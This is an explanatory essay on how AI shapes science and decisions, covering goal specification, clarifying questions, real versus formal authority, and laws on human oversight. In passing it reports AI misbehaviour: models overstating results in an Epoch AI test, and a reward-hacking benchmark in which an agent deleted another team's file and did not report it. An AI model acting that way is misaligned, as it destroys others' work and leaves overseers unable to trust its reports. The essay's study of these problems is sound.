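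New concepts also tend to come from what mathematicians do after a proof, and AI may be changing this pattern. In July 2026, a person using the model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture said that if a map built from polynomials scales areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. For example, the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$ leaves areas unchanged, and the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y - x^2)$ undoes it. Anyone can check the counterexample with a brief calculation. But the mathematician Terence Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation to make it digestible, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

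Tao also said that, more broadly, the people who prompt the models often can't answer questions about the results or give talks on them. He described fewer seminars and collaborations following the results, few newcomers entering the area, and researchers keeping promising directions to themselves for fear that someone with a model will get there first. If Tao is right, mathematicians could get more answers but have fewer of the conversations that lead them to new questions. This is one mathematician's observation rather than a measurement. The pattern also depends partly on people's behaviour, since prompters could study the proof or ask the model to explain it.

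### Machines that do AI research

AI companies want to automate their own research, and they measure their progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) studied tasks that researchers gave to its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these without further help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Someone had specified both kinds of task, so AI still has many weaknesses unrelated to choosing a framework. Because researchers chose which tasks to delegate, the figures exclude any they thought it pointless to hand over.

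The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks come with their goals and limits already stated, so the finding is evidence that AI is speeding up the improvement of AI at optimising within frameworks. This progress doesn't require AI to be good at choosing research directions, because people can keep choosing them while the rest of the work gets faster.

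In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested whether two models could come up with a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The researchers checked that the models had not seen the human method and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

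Here people chose the problem and the measure, and the machine had to add a new option, as the person who thought of telephone visits did for the clinic. The low scores are good evidence that these two models could not do this reliably. But the comparison is a hard one, because Epoch AI picked a method that had worked out of everything a large community of researchers had tried, and most of those researchers would not have found it in a few weeks either. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. Such leaks spoil tests about last year as well as tests about 1905.

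A model may also solve a problem differently from the people who first solved it. In an experiment with 1,214 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, language models had to propose a solution to each paper's research problem using only what they had learned in training. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against 20 experts in a smaller study, rated more than 70% of the problems as solved. The models arrived at the published solution less than 19% of the time. They did worst when a solution required an analogy from a distant field, the kind of step Mullainathan missed in the Erdős result. The gap between 70% and 19% also suggests that a system could fail the Einstein test, by not reproducing a historical theory, and still have found something useful.

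AI agents have done poorly when other researchers judge their research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two projects that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few for a general conclusion. Still, these agents had the question and could do the technical work, so they fell short because they didn't know what would count as a good answer.

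### More papers on fewer subjects

The tests described so far looked at what AI can do by itself. Most scientists use it as a tool, and how they use it affects which questions science as a whole takes up. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers and used a language model to identify those whose research had relied on AI. To measure the range of subjects, they represented papers as points in a space where similar papers lie close together, then compared how widely the points spread for papers that used AI and papers that didn't.

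Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of subjects shrank by 4.63%, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Research that used AI tended to concentrate on popular subjects with plenty of data. The fall in engagement fits Tao's impression of mathematics, although the study covered earlier and mostly much simpler uses of AI.

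The narrowing doesn't prove that AI can't open up new subjects, because it could also result from how universities reward research. Suppose a researcher has 300 hours a year, and a paper takes 100 hours on any subject. The researcher writes three papers, two on subjects with plenty of data and one on a subject with very little. Then a tool cuts the time for data-rich papers to a third. If the university rewards the number of papers, the researcher drops the third subject and writes nine data-rich papers a year. Output has tripled and the range of subjects has shrunk, although the researcher could study the neglected subject just as well as before. Returning to that subject would be worthwhile only if the university counted one paper on it as more than three data-rich papers.

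Nobody in this example asked the tool to choose a subject. The same is true of nearly all the papers in the study, which predate AI systems that could propose research questions with any success. The narrowing is therefore mostly evidence about scientists and the people who reward them. Shalyt and colleagues reached a similar view of physics, where developers kept building predictive systems because prediction was rewarded. The tools also contribute to the narrowing, since they save time only where there are data to learn from. The study can't show that AI caused the extra papers. Ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may have been the first to adopt AI, and they would have published more anyway.

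Research could narrow in a different way once scientists do ask machines what to study. Jimenez and colleagues worry that systems trained on the same texts will recommend the same methods, and that AI reviewers will favour proposals that resemble past work. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, five guesses by GPT-4.1 included a correct one about 73% of the time, and the rate was nearly the same for periods that its training data might have covered. If scientists treat accurate forecasts as advice, they will tend to study what their field was already going to study. They could also use the forecasts to find questions their colleagues are likely to neglect, and work on those.

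## Evidence on how far people can state their goals to a machine

In nearly all of AI's successes in science, somebody first stated the problem in a form a machine could work on. If people could do this once for a clinic or a school district, they would have little left to do afterwards. How much they have left depends on how fully they can say what they want at the start, and on what the machine does about the goals they can't put into words.

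### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much human effort a task takes when an AI agent does the work. The task consists of $E$ decisions. In a fraction $\nu$ of them, which Liang calls novel, the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. For every decision, the person also spends some effort on checking the output ($c_v$), correcting errors ($c_c$) and dividing the task into pieces the agent can handle ($c_d$). Total human effort is

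$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

A better agent makes the numbers in the bracket smaller. But as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Human effort stops growing with the size of the task only when all four are zero, which requires a person to state the goal completely and a machine to check the result. AlphaEvolve comes close to this during a single experiment, because once a mathematician has written the evaluation function, the system can try ten or ten thousand programs without further help.

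Liang's example is an instruction to take \$10,000 and build an app that earns \$100,000 a year. The founder can state that goal in a minute and check the accounts to see whether it was met. If she has no other wishes, her effort is the same however complicated the app is. But she might reject an app that operates in a legal grey area, collapses in its sixth month, or serves customers she can't support. She may not know she has these preferences until the agent proposes something that violates them.

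Suppose the app takes 2,000 decisions, one in 20 involves a preference of this kind, and each of those takes her 15 minutes. She would spend 25 hours on them. An agent that has to consult her on only one decision in 100 would cut this to 5 hours, but with the same agent, an app twice as large would take 10 hours.

As Liang acknowledges, this proportionality follows from the model's assumptions that every decision takes the same effort and that the novel fraction stays fixed. Liang also cites a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing that the tools had made them 20% faster. That is consistent with specifying and checking taking a lot of effort, but the trial compares working with and without AI, and doesn't show how effort grows as tasks get larger. The tools of early 2025 are also long out of date.

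The weakest assumption is that the agent doesn't learn during the task. Suppose the founder has 50 preferences that matter to the app, each novel decision depends on one of them at random, and the agent remembers her answers. After $n$ novel decisions, the expected number of questions she has answered is

$$50\,\big(1 - 0.98^{\,n}\big)$$

That is about 32 after 50 decisions and almost exactly 50 after 500. From then on the app can grow without taking more of her time, except for checking. Liang names learning of this kind as the most likely way for the model to fail, but sets it aside because current agents don't adjust their weights during a task. But an agent can learn without changing its weights, for example by keeping a note that the founder refuses to make gambling apps.

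A note won't settle every case. She may still have to decide whether a prize draw counts as gambling, and a larger project may raise new questions. So the size of the bottleneck depends on how quickly people run out of new things to want, which Liang's evidence doesn't measure.

### What AI can guess

The model also gives no estimate of how many decisions are novel, because it defines them as the ones the agent can't predict. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gives a rough idea. It tested what language models do when a prompt leaves out a requirement. On average, they met 41.1% of the unstated requirements in at least 98% of their answers. Stronger models met more, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 44.7%. The models met 65.2% of the unstated requirements that came from prompts developers were already using.

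Most people would want much of what the models guessed, such as a summary at the start of a long answer. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) similarly left details out of requests and found that GPT-4o completed 33% of them correctly by guessing. For example, a model asked how "the stock" was doing today might assume that the user meant the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index.

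The assumption that AI can't guess missing preferences is therefore not true in general, and current models probably guess better than the older ones used in both tests. The assumption is more accurate for preferences that set one person apart from others. An agent can guess that the founder doesn't want to be sued, because hardly anyone does, but it needs to know a good deal about her to guess which customers she can support.

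A model's guesses about what users want can also get worse when the model is updated. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that when developers switched to a new version of a model, its performance dropped almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A model also often gives no sign that it has guessed. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models on sets of programming tasks with incomplete instructions, with ten attempts at each task. In 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the set, all ten programs did the same thing. On those tasks, a user who compared the programs to check for ambiguity would have wrongly concluded that the instructions were clear.

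If an agent correctly guesses 41 of the founder's 100 preferences but doesn't indicate which, she has less to correct in the app but still has to check all 100.

### Two goals that people got wrong

People can also state a goal completely and get exactly what they asked for, but find that it was the wrong goal. In the 2010s, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes meant to give extra care, such as more time with nurses, to people with the greatest health needs. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost, reasoning that sicker people cost more.

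Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors showed in *Science* in 2019 that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. At the same risk score, Black patients therefore had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The hospital in the study automatically flagged the 3% of patients with the highest scores, of whom 17.7% were Black. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if the hospital had kept replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

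The developer had chosen the wrong objective, and the hospitals accepted it when they bought the product. More accurate prediction wouldn't have helped, since the algorithm would only have become better at finding expensive patients. The researchers contacted the developer, which confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients. Together they then found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

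When the researchers trained their own versions of the algorithm, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the target was total cost and 26.7% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. Even when the goal is to predict illness, somebody has to decide whether five mild conditions count for more than one severe one.

In Boston, the problem was what the objective left out. The city's schools shared a fleet of buses, so their starting times affected how many the district needed. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote an algorithm that redesigned the bus routes for the existing school hours. It let the district run 50 fewer buses and saved about \$5 million a year.

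The district then asked for new starting times as well. The School Committee, which governs the district, voted for priorities that included later starts for teenagers and earlier finishes for young children. The resulting timetable would have raised the share of high school students starting after 8 a.m. from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. It would also have changed the hours of about 85% of the schools, with some primary schools opening at 7:15 a.m. Parents who had arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours protested. The superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after publishing it, but the district kept the new bus routes.

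The School Committee and the district's officials chose the framework badly, because they gave too little weight to how much each family's schedule would have to change. The algorithm served their stated priorities well. Withdrawing the plan may not have been right, though, because the old hours were bad for many teenagers and the parents who protested most loudly didn't necessarily speak for the rest.

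People noticed the Boston mistake within days because every parent could look up their child's school and see how the plan would affect them. Patients never saw their risk scores, and couldn't have told from one score that the objective was wrong. Discovering that took outside researchers with access to thousands of medical records.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that in many failures of current AI, the system optimises well but for the wrong objective. They offer a theoretical framework and don't count these failures, so it is unclear how many there are. They also suggest that a system should treat asking for clarification as an action it can choose, just like answering.

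### Inferring goals from choices

People who can't say what they want may still show it in what they choose. While ordinary optimisation finds the best action for a given objective, *inverse optimisation* starts with an action someone chose and looks for an objective under which it would have been best.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this in *XChoice* to records of how 4,307 Americans spent a day. Their model assumes that each person gives every activity a weight and gets less from each extra minute of it, at a rate that makes the best plan divide the day in proportion to the weights. The average day included 578 minutes of sleep and personal care and 247 minutes of work, so the implied weights are 40% and 17%.

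These weights describe what people want only if they spend their time as they would like. Someone who works nights because no other job is available, or stays up too late looking at a phone, will seem to care little about sleep.

One common way to allow for mistakes is to suppose that people usually pick the better of two options, $A$ and $B$, but slip more often when the options are close:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_A - u_B)}}$$

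Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are what the options are worth to the person, and $\beta$ is how carefully the person chooses. Suppose a clinic manager books a routine patient (A) ahead of a complex one (B) 73% of the time. Then $\beta(u_A - u_B)$ is about 1. The manager may have a strong preference for booking the routine patient first but choose carelessly (a difference of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.1), or have a slight preference and choose carefully (a difference of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 2). More records of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise, but we still couldn't tell from them which explanation is right.

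The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. If the manager always books routine patients first because she hasn't realised that complex ones gain more per hour, her choices imply that $w$, the weight on each patient seen, is above two-thirds. She might reject that figure if she saw the arithmetic. Correcting for her mistake would require knowing her goal, which is what the machine is meant to infer from her choices.

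Qi and colleagues also asked five language models from 2024 and 2025 to fill in each survey respondent's day from a description that included age, earnings and race. They then compared the weights implied by the models' answers with those implied by the respondents' real days, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and negative numbers mean an opposing one. Claude 3.7 did best, with 0.78 for work, while Qwen-2.5 scored below zero for all three activities compared. Most models greatly understated how Black respondents' time use differed from other people's, or got the direction of the difference wrong. A machine that infers what people want from the groups they belong to could repeat the health algorithm's error in another form.

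Corrections can be more informative than ordinary choices, because a person who changes a machine's plan has seen it and found it wanting. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, use such corrections to repair faulty optimisation models. In their simplest example, a manufacturer makes $x$ motors and assembles $y$ machines, and the software solves

$$\max\; 2x + 5y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x + 3y \le 10, \;\; x + y \le 4$$

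with $x$ and $y$ whole numbers. The best answer is no motors and three machines, which is absurd because each machine needs a motor and nobody told the software. The user changes the plan to two of each.

The correction fits the missing rule, $x \ge y$. But it would also fit if there were no such rule and a motor were worth 4 instead of 2, because two of each would then score 18, more than any other plan. The two explanations can lead to different plans when circumstances change. If the second limit rises from 4 to 5, the true rule still gives two of each, but the wrong explanation gives five motors and no machines.

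Bouscary and colleagues use a language model to choose between such explanations because it can draw on general knowledge, such as the fact that machines contain motors. Their system repaired 78.9% of 38 faulty models of nine kinds, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative method. This is a good result for a system that never asks the user anything. In most of the tests, however, the corrected plans were the best possible under a true model that the researchers had written, whereas real planners make corrections out of habit or in a hurry. The language model's general knowledge is also least useful where a firm does things in its own way.

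### From a plain description to a plan

Language models can also write the first version of an optimisation model. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces this work from NL4OPT, an early project that turned word problems into equations, to recent systems that learn from whether a solver can find an answer to the equations they write.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful test because it separates the difficulty of the mathematics from the difficulty of getting the information. The researchers gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When the models received every relevant fact at the start, their first plan was impossible to carry out on 5% to 28% of the tasks, depending on the model. When a simulated person, with replies modelled on those of real people,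 withheld some of the facts until asked, the figure rose to between 58% and 98%.

Tang and colleagues also give each plan a loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. The best model's average loss rose from 0.03 with all the facts to 0.60 without them. So this model could turn a complete description into a good plan, and nearly all of its loss in the second case came from the incomplete description. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) warns that accuracy on benchmarks doesn't establish reliability in real use, and that people should verify the optimization models that AI writes.

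### Asking the right questions

An agent that lacks facts can ask for them, but not every fact is worth a question. Tang and colleagues measure the value of a fact by the harm of not knowing it. If $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ when the fact is false and $\ell_1(x)$ the loss when it is true, the value is

$$\Delta = \min_x \, \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\}$$

This is the loss that even the safest plan can incur, a measure called *minimax regret* that goes back to Savage. One task is to blend ingredients for sweets, where the best possible profit is \$2,800. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, the expected profit would be \$3,250, but the best blend is the same at either price, so $\Delta$ is zero and asking about the price would not improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and if that price is unknown, even the safest blend could fall 9.3% short of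 the best.

Each task also contained facts that resembled the important ones but made no difference to the best plan. For example, one vehicle might have to be back by 10:00, which mattered, and another by 10:40, which didn't. The four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes. They did only slightly better than they would have by asking about objects at random.

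The test is somewhat harder than real life, because the person holding the facts could answer only questions about specific objects. If an agent asked a real dispatcher "Is there anything else I should know?", the dispatcher would often mention a driver who has to leave early.

Other tests from 2026 also show agents asking too little. When *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed from each question the thing it was about, five models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. The phone-operating agents in *iPrefBench* (2026) obtained at most 44.3% of the information only the user could supply. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer, only two models asked questions in more than 5% of attempts to find information: GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%). Across all models, just 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had left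 out, while more than half concerned one the user had already stated.

Developers can probably fix this weakness through training, since a machine that can solve the planning problem seems able to learn to ask good questions. An agent could work out which missing facts would change its plan and ask about those first.

People's answers are harder to improve. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people who played the person holding the facts. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the same role without special preparation left it out 7% of the time, so tests with simulated users can greatly overstate how easy it is to learn what people know.

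People were still good at helping the agent fix unworkable plans. In 22 of the tasks, with one model, 32.9% of first plans were unworkable when people held the facts, and this fell to 7.6% after at most two revisions. A rejected plan gives the person and the agent something definite to discuss, as failed experiments did for the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve. Relying on revisions is sensible when the first plan is only a draft, but not when it is acted on immediately, for example by sending a driver out on the road.

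### Trying out a goal before adopting it

If people discover what they want by reacting to plans, a machine can let them react before a plan is carried out. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a design they call "branch and compare goals". The system keeps pursuing its current goal while it simulates the results of pursuing several others. People compare the results, keep the current goal or propose a new one, and record their reasons. A new goal takes effect only after whoever has the authority approves it, so a passing remark can't redirect the system.

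Google's What-If Tool already does part of this. It lets users set the relative weight of false alarms and missed cases, and shows how a classifier's cut-off and errors would change. A hospital could similarly see which patients it would flag based on cost, illness or a mixture of the two. If Boston's parents had been able to look up their own school's hours under several sets of priorities before the School Committee voted, they would probably have raised the objection that sank the plan early enough to change the objective.

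Zhu and colleagues list several drawbacks. Making and comparing branches takes time, and people with clear, stable goals can simply state them. The choice of branches also influences the outcome, so people need to be able to reject them all. The proposal rests on two imaginary cases, and nobody has measured whether it leads people to goals they are happier with later. A simulation can also leave out what people would mind most. For example, a timetable shows a 7:15 start but not what it is like to get a five-year-old out of the house in the dark every morning.

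### Meeting the measure and missing the purpose

Even after people have settled on a goal, an agent may satisfy its wording in a way they would never have accepted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

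| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates range from about one run in 125 to five in eight. Small differences between them mean little because there were only 25 scenarios. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for sampling error to explain. The rates are specific to Gray Swan's scenarios, though, and there would be less cheating in an office with fewer opportunities for it.

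The size of the gap affects how much work it takes to state goals. A human colleague knows without being told that freeing up space doesn't include destroying other people's work. If a model cheats in most runs, somebody has to write down every such limit or inspect everything the model does, whereas people using a model that rarely cheats can leave many of the obvious limits unsaid. The $\nu$ and $c_v$ in Liang's formula therefore depend heavily on which model a firm uses, and developers can reduce them. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although they are different kinds of model.

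However, a low cheating rate doesn't help when the stated purpose is mistaken. The American health algorithm predicted costs, as its developer intended, without exploiting any loophole. A perfectly obedient agent with the same instructions would have flagged the same patients.

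## Whether those who formally decide still decide in practice

The hospitals that used the American health algorithm kept the right to choose which patients got extra care, and they could have ignored its scores. But the developer's mistaken objective largely determined which patients they considered. In the 1990s, economists studying bosses and subordinates explained how this can happen.

### Why a boss approves what she hasn't studied

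*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why someone with formal authority often lacks real authority. In its model, an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who can overrule him. She can also investigate the projects herself, and if she learns what they are worth, she picks her favourite. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because it is probably tolerable and a project she picked blindly could be disastrous. He then has real authority, even though she could have said no.

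Let $B$ be the value to her of her favourite project, and $\alpha$ the share of that value she gets on average from his favourite. If she becomes informed with probability $E$ and he does with probability $e$, her expected benefit, before counting the cost of her own effort, is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

Suppose $B$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.7, $E$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.9. She chooses the project herself 10% of the time, and he effectively chooses it 81% of the time. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to choose, so no project goes ahead.

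Being informed is worth $B(1-e\alpha)$ more to the principal than being uninformed. With $B = 100$, this is 65 if the agent is informed half the time ($e = 0.5$) and his favourite gives her 70% of what she wants ($\alpha = 0.7$). It is less than 10 if both figures are 95%. If investigating takes effort worth 20, she will investigate the first agent's proposals and approve the second's without checking. She therefore gives up the most control to the agent who knows most and whose aims are closest to hers, and at first she loses little by doing so. If his aims later drifted away from hers, she would no longer be checking his proposals.

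Aghion and Tirole list other things that shift real authority downwards, including a boss with too many subordinates, decisions that can't wait, and several superiors who must all agree before they intervene. Company directors who ignore the annual report until they receive it usually have to approve it. Software that drafts hundreds of decisions a day can create both overload and urgency.

In the original model, a boss also gains something from knowing less, because subordinates work harder on proposals that she is unlikely to overturn. Software doesn't need that incentive. An uninformed boss still has some power if her subordinates can prove facts about their projects, because she can refuse to approve a project until they show that it isn't harmful. For example, the clinic's board could demand proof that a schedule leaves no emergency patient waiting, even if the board doesn't understand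 the rest of the schedule.

### When reading stops being worthwhile

Suppose a mistake costs $100 and a check that catches it costs $3. If 10% of decisions contain a mistake, a check prevents $10 of losses on average and is worth making. If only 1% do, it prevents $1, so a sensible reviewer approves the decision unread. Checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 3%.

But she also stops learning what the error rate is. If a software update raised it to 5%, checking would be worthwhile again, but she wouldn't know. Reading a random 100 of the 1,000 decisions would cost 300 and turn up about one mistake at the old rate or five at the new one.

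These checks compare each decision with the objective that somebody gave the software. Suppose that objective is wrong, and each decision is worth 5 less than it would be under the right one. Over 1,000 decisions the loss is 5,000, five times the loss from the mistakes. A reviewer who read all 1,000 would pass every correctly calculated one, whether the error rate was 10% or zero. Finding the problem takes a different kind of inquiry, such as Obermeyer's comparison of risk scores with medical records, and a falling error rate gives nobody a reason to start one. A nurse who knows the patients might still sense that something is wrong, but only if she reads the cases.

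### Choosing a less reliable AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a person and an AI that work on the same decision. Suppose the AI has the final say and finds the organisation's best option with probability $E$. When it fails, the organisation depends on an employee, whose favourite option is worth a share $\alpha$ of the best one. Employees put in less effort the more often the AI will decide anyway, and may "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest version, the employee has an answer ready with probability $1-E$, so the organisation gets, as a share of the best possible result,

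$$E + \alpha(1-E)^2$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the organisation gets 0.90 with no AI, 0.73 with an AI that succeeds half the time and 0.84 with one that succeeds 80% of the time. An AI has to succeed about 89% of the time to be better than no AI. An organisation that can't get one that good may prefer a less reliable AI, or what Athey and colleagues call an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that she works hard to find something better. If a perfect AI were available, the organisation would use it and give it the final say.

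The example favours the employee by assuming that she always finds an answer when working alone. If she found one only half the time, the second term would be half as large and every improvement in the AI would help. The argument for a worse AI therefore holds only if people are capable on their own and make much less effort when they get help.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Those who received better AI advice judged job applications less accurately than those who received worse advice. They also spent less time on each application and accepted the AI's recommendation more often.

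There are better ways to keep people attentive than buying bad software. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners watch, and an organisation could similarly plant known mistakes among a reviewer's cases. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching them has a reason to read the cases even when real mistakes are rare. But whoever plants the mistakes has to know what counts as one, so this method doesn't help when the objective itself is wrong.

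### Head office and the shops

AI can also change which people hold authority. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move decisions towards the centre, because it turns local knowledge into data and lets headquarters process more of that data. Their longest-running example is Walmart, which began linking its shops to head office by satellite in 1987. Head-office managers took over from shop managers in deciding what each shop stocked and in what quantities. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses fell from about half of American retail sales and employment to about a third. These changes came before modern AI, so they show that information technology can accompany centralisation, but not how much AI will add to it.

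AI could also move decisions away from headquarters, according to Goldfarb's *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. Headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, for example about marketing and supply chains. A restaurant owner whose AI supplied that knowledge might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb adds that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have, and that it may spread as quickly as the internet did. Platforms such as Shopify already let small sellers use sophisticated tools while making their own business decisions.

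Which effect is stronger probably depends on who has the data. The restaurant owner can rent the same model as the franchise, but not the sales records of its other 500 restaurants.

Neither outcome guarantees that people keep real authority. Executives can run 500 shops with AI only because it processes information that they can't, so they have more to oversee than they can follow. Agrawal and colleagues sketched this problem in slides on "Inattention and Real Machine Authority", in which a person's judgment gets worse as they monitor more situations. The independent restaurant owner has only one business to watch, but she too may do little more than approve the AI's choices if it forecasts demand, orders the food and proposes the menu.

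### What the law reserves for people

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be "a natural person", so an AI can't sit on a board. California and Nevada have the same rule (*Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*). Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that companies should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones.

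Delaware law doesn't require directors to run the company themselves, because the statute lets others manage it "under the direction of" the board. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, doesn't repeat the requirement that a director be a "natural person". The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and carefully selected experts. These provisions don't forbid a board from adopting every plan that management drafts with AI. But directors must act in good faith, so a board that never looked at anything would be taking a legal risk.

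In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, such as the refusal of a loan, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

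Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. Under European regulators' guidance, such token approval doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which a lender relied heavily. In effect, the court considered who had real authority rather than who had signed the refusal. But Article 22 protects individuals from particular decisions. It doesn't stop a company from letting AI choose its products or close a factory, and it doesn't require a person to have chosen the criteria for a loan.

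In early 2026, the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected to a European Commission proposal to stop framing the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then reported that a compromise text among the member states appeared to drop this change.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the police and border authorities can be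 exempt. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mentions delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

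Once they apply, the duties will guarantee that somebody can overrule the machine, but they won't require anyone to use that power. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says that the duty of awareness is hard to enforce and that the law pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause the bias. The reviewer in the checking example would still approve decisions unread when the error rate is 1%, even if aware of automation bias. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

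None of the three laws separates the power to choose a system's objective from the power to operate it. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) argues for something close to this, dividing the powers to set an algorithm's rules, carry them out and judge the results. That would address a wrong objective more directly than giving a person a stop button, provided the judges don't measure results by the objective they are meant to judge.

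### Shops run by AI agents

In the *Project Vend* experiment (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The two companies set the objective, which was to make a profit. Claude chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

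The shop lost money. A customer offered \$100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs about \$15 online, and the AI said only that it would keep the request in mind. Another asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal. Other customers then wanted metal cubes too, and the AI sold them at a loss. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one of them questioned offering a staff discount in a shop where about 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff, the AI announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The AI had been put in charge of the shop, but its customers often had real authority over prices.

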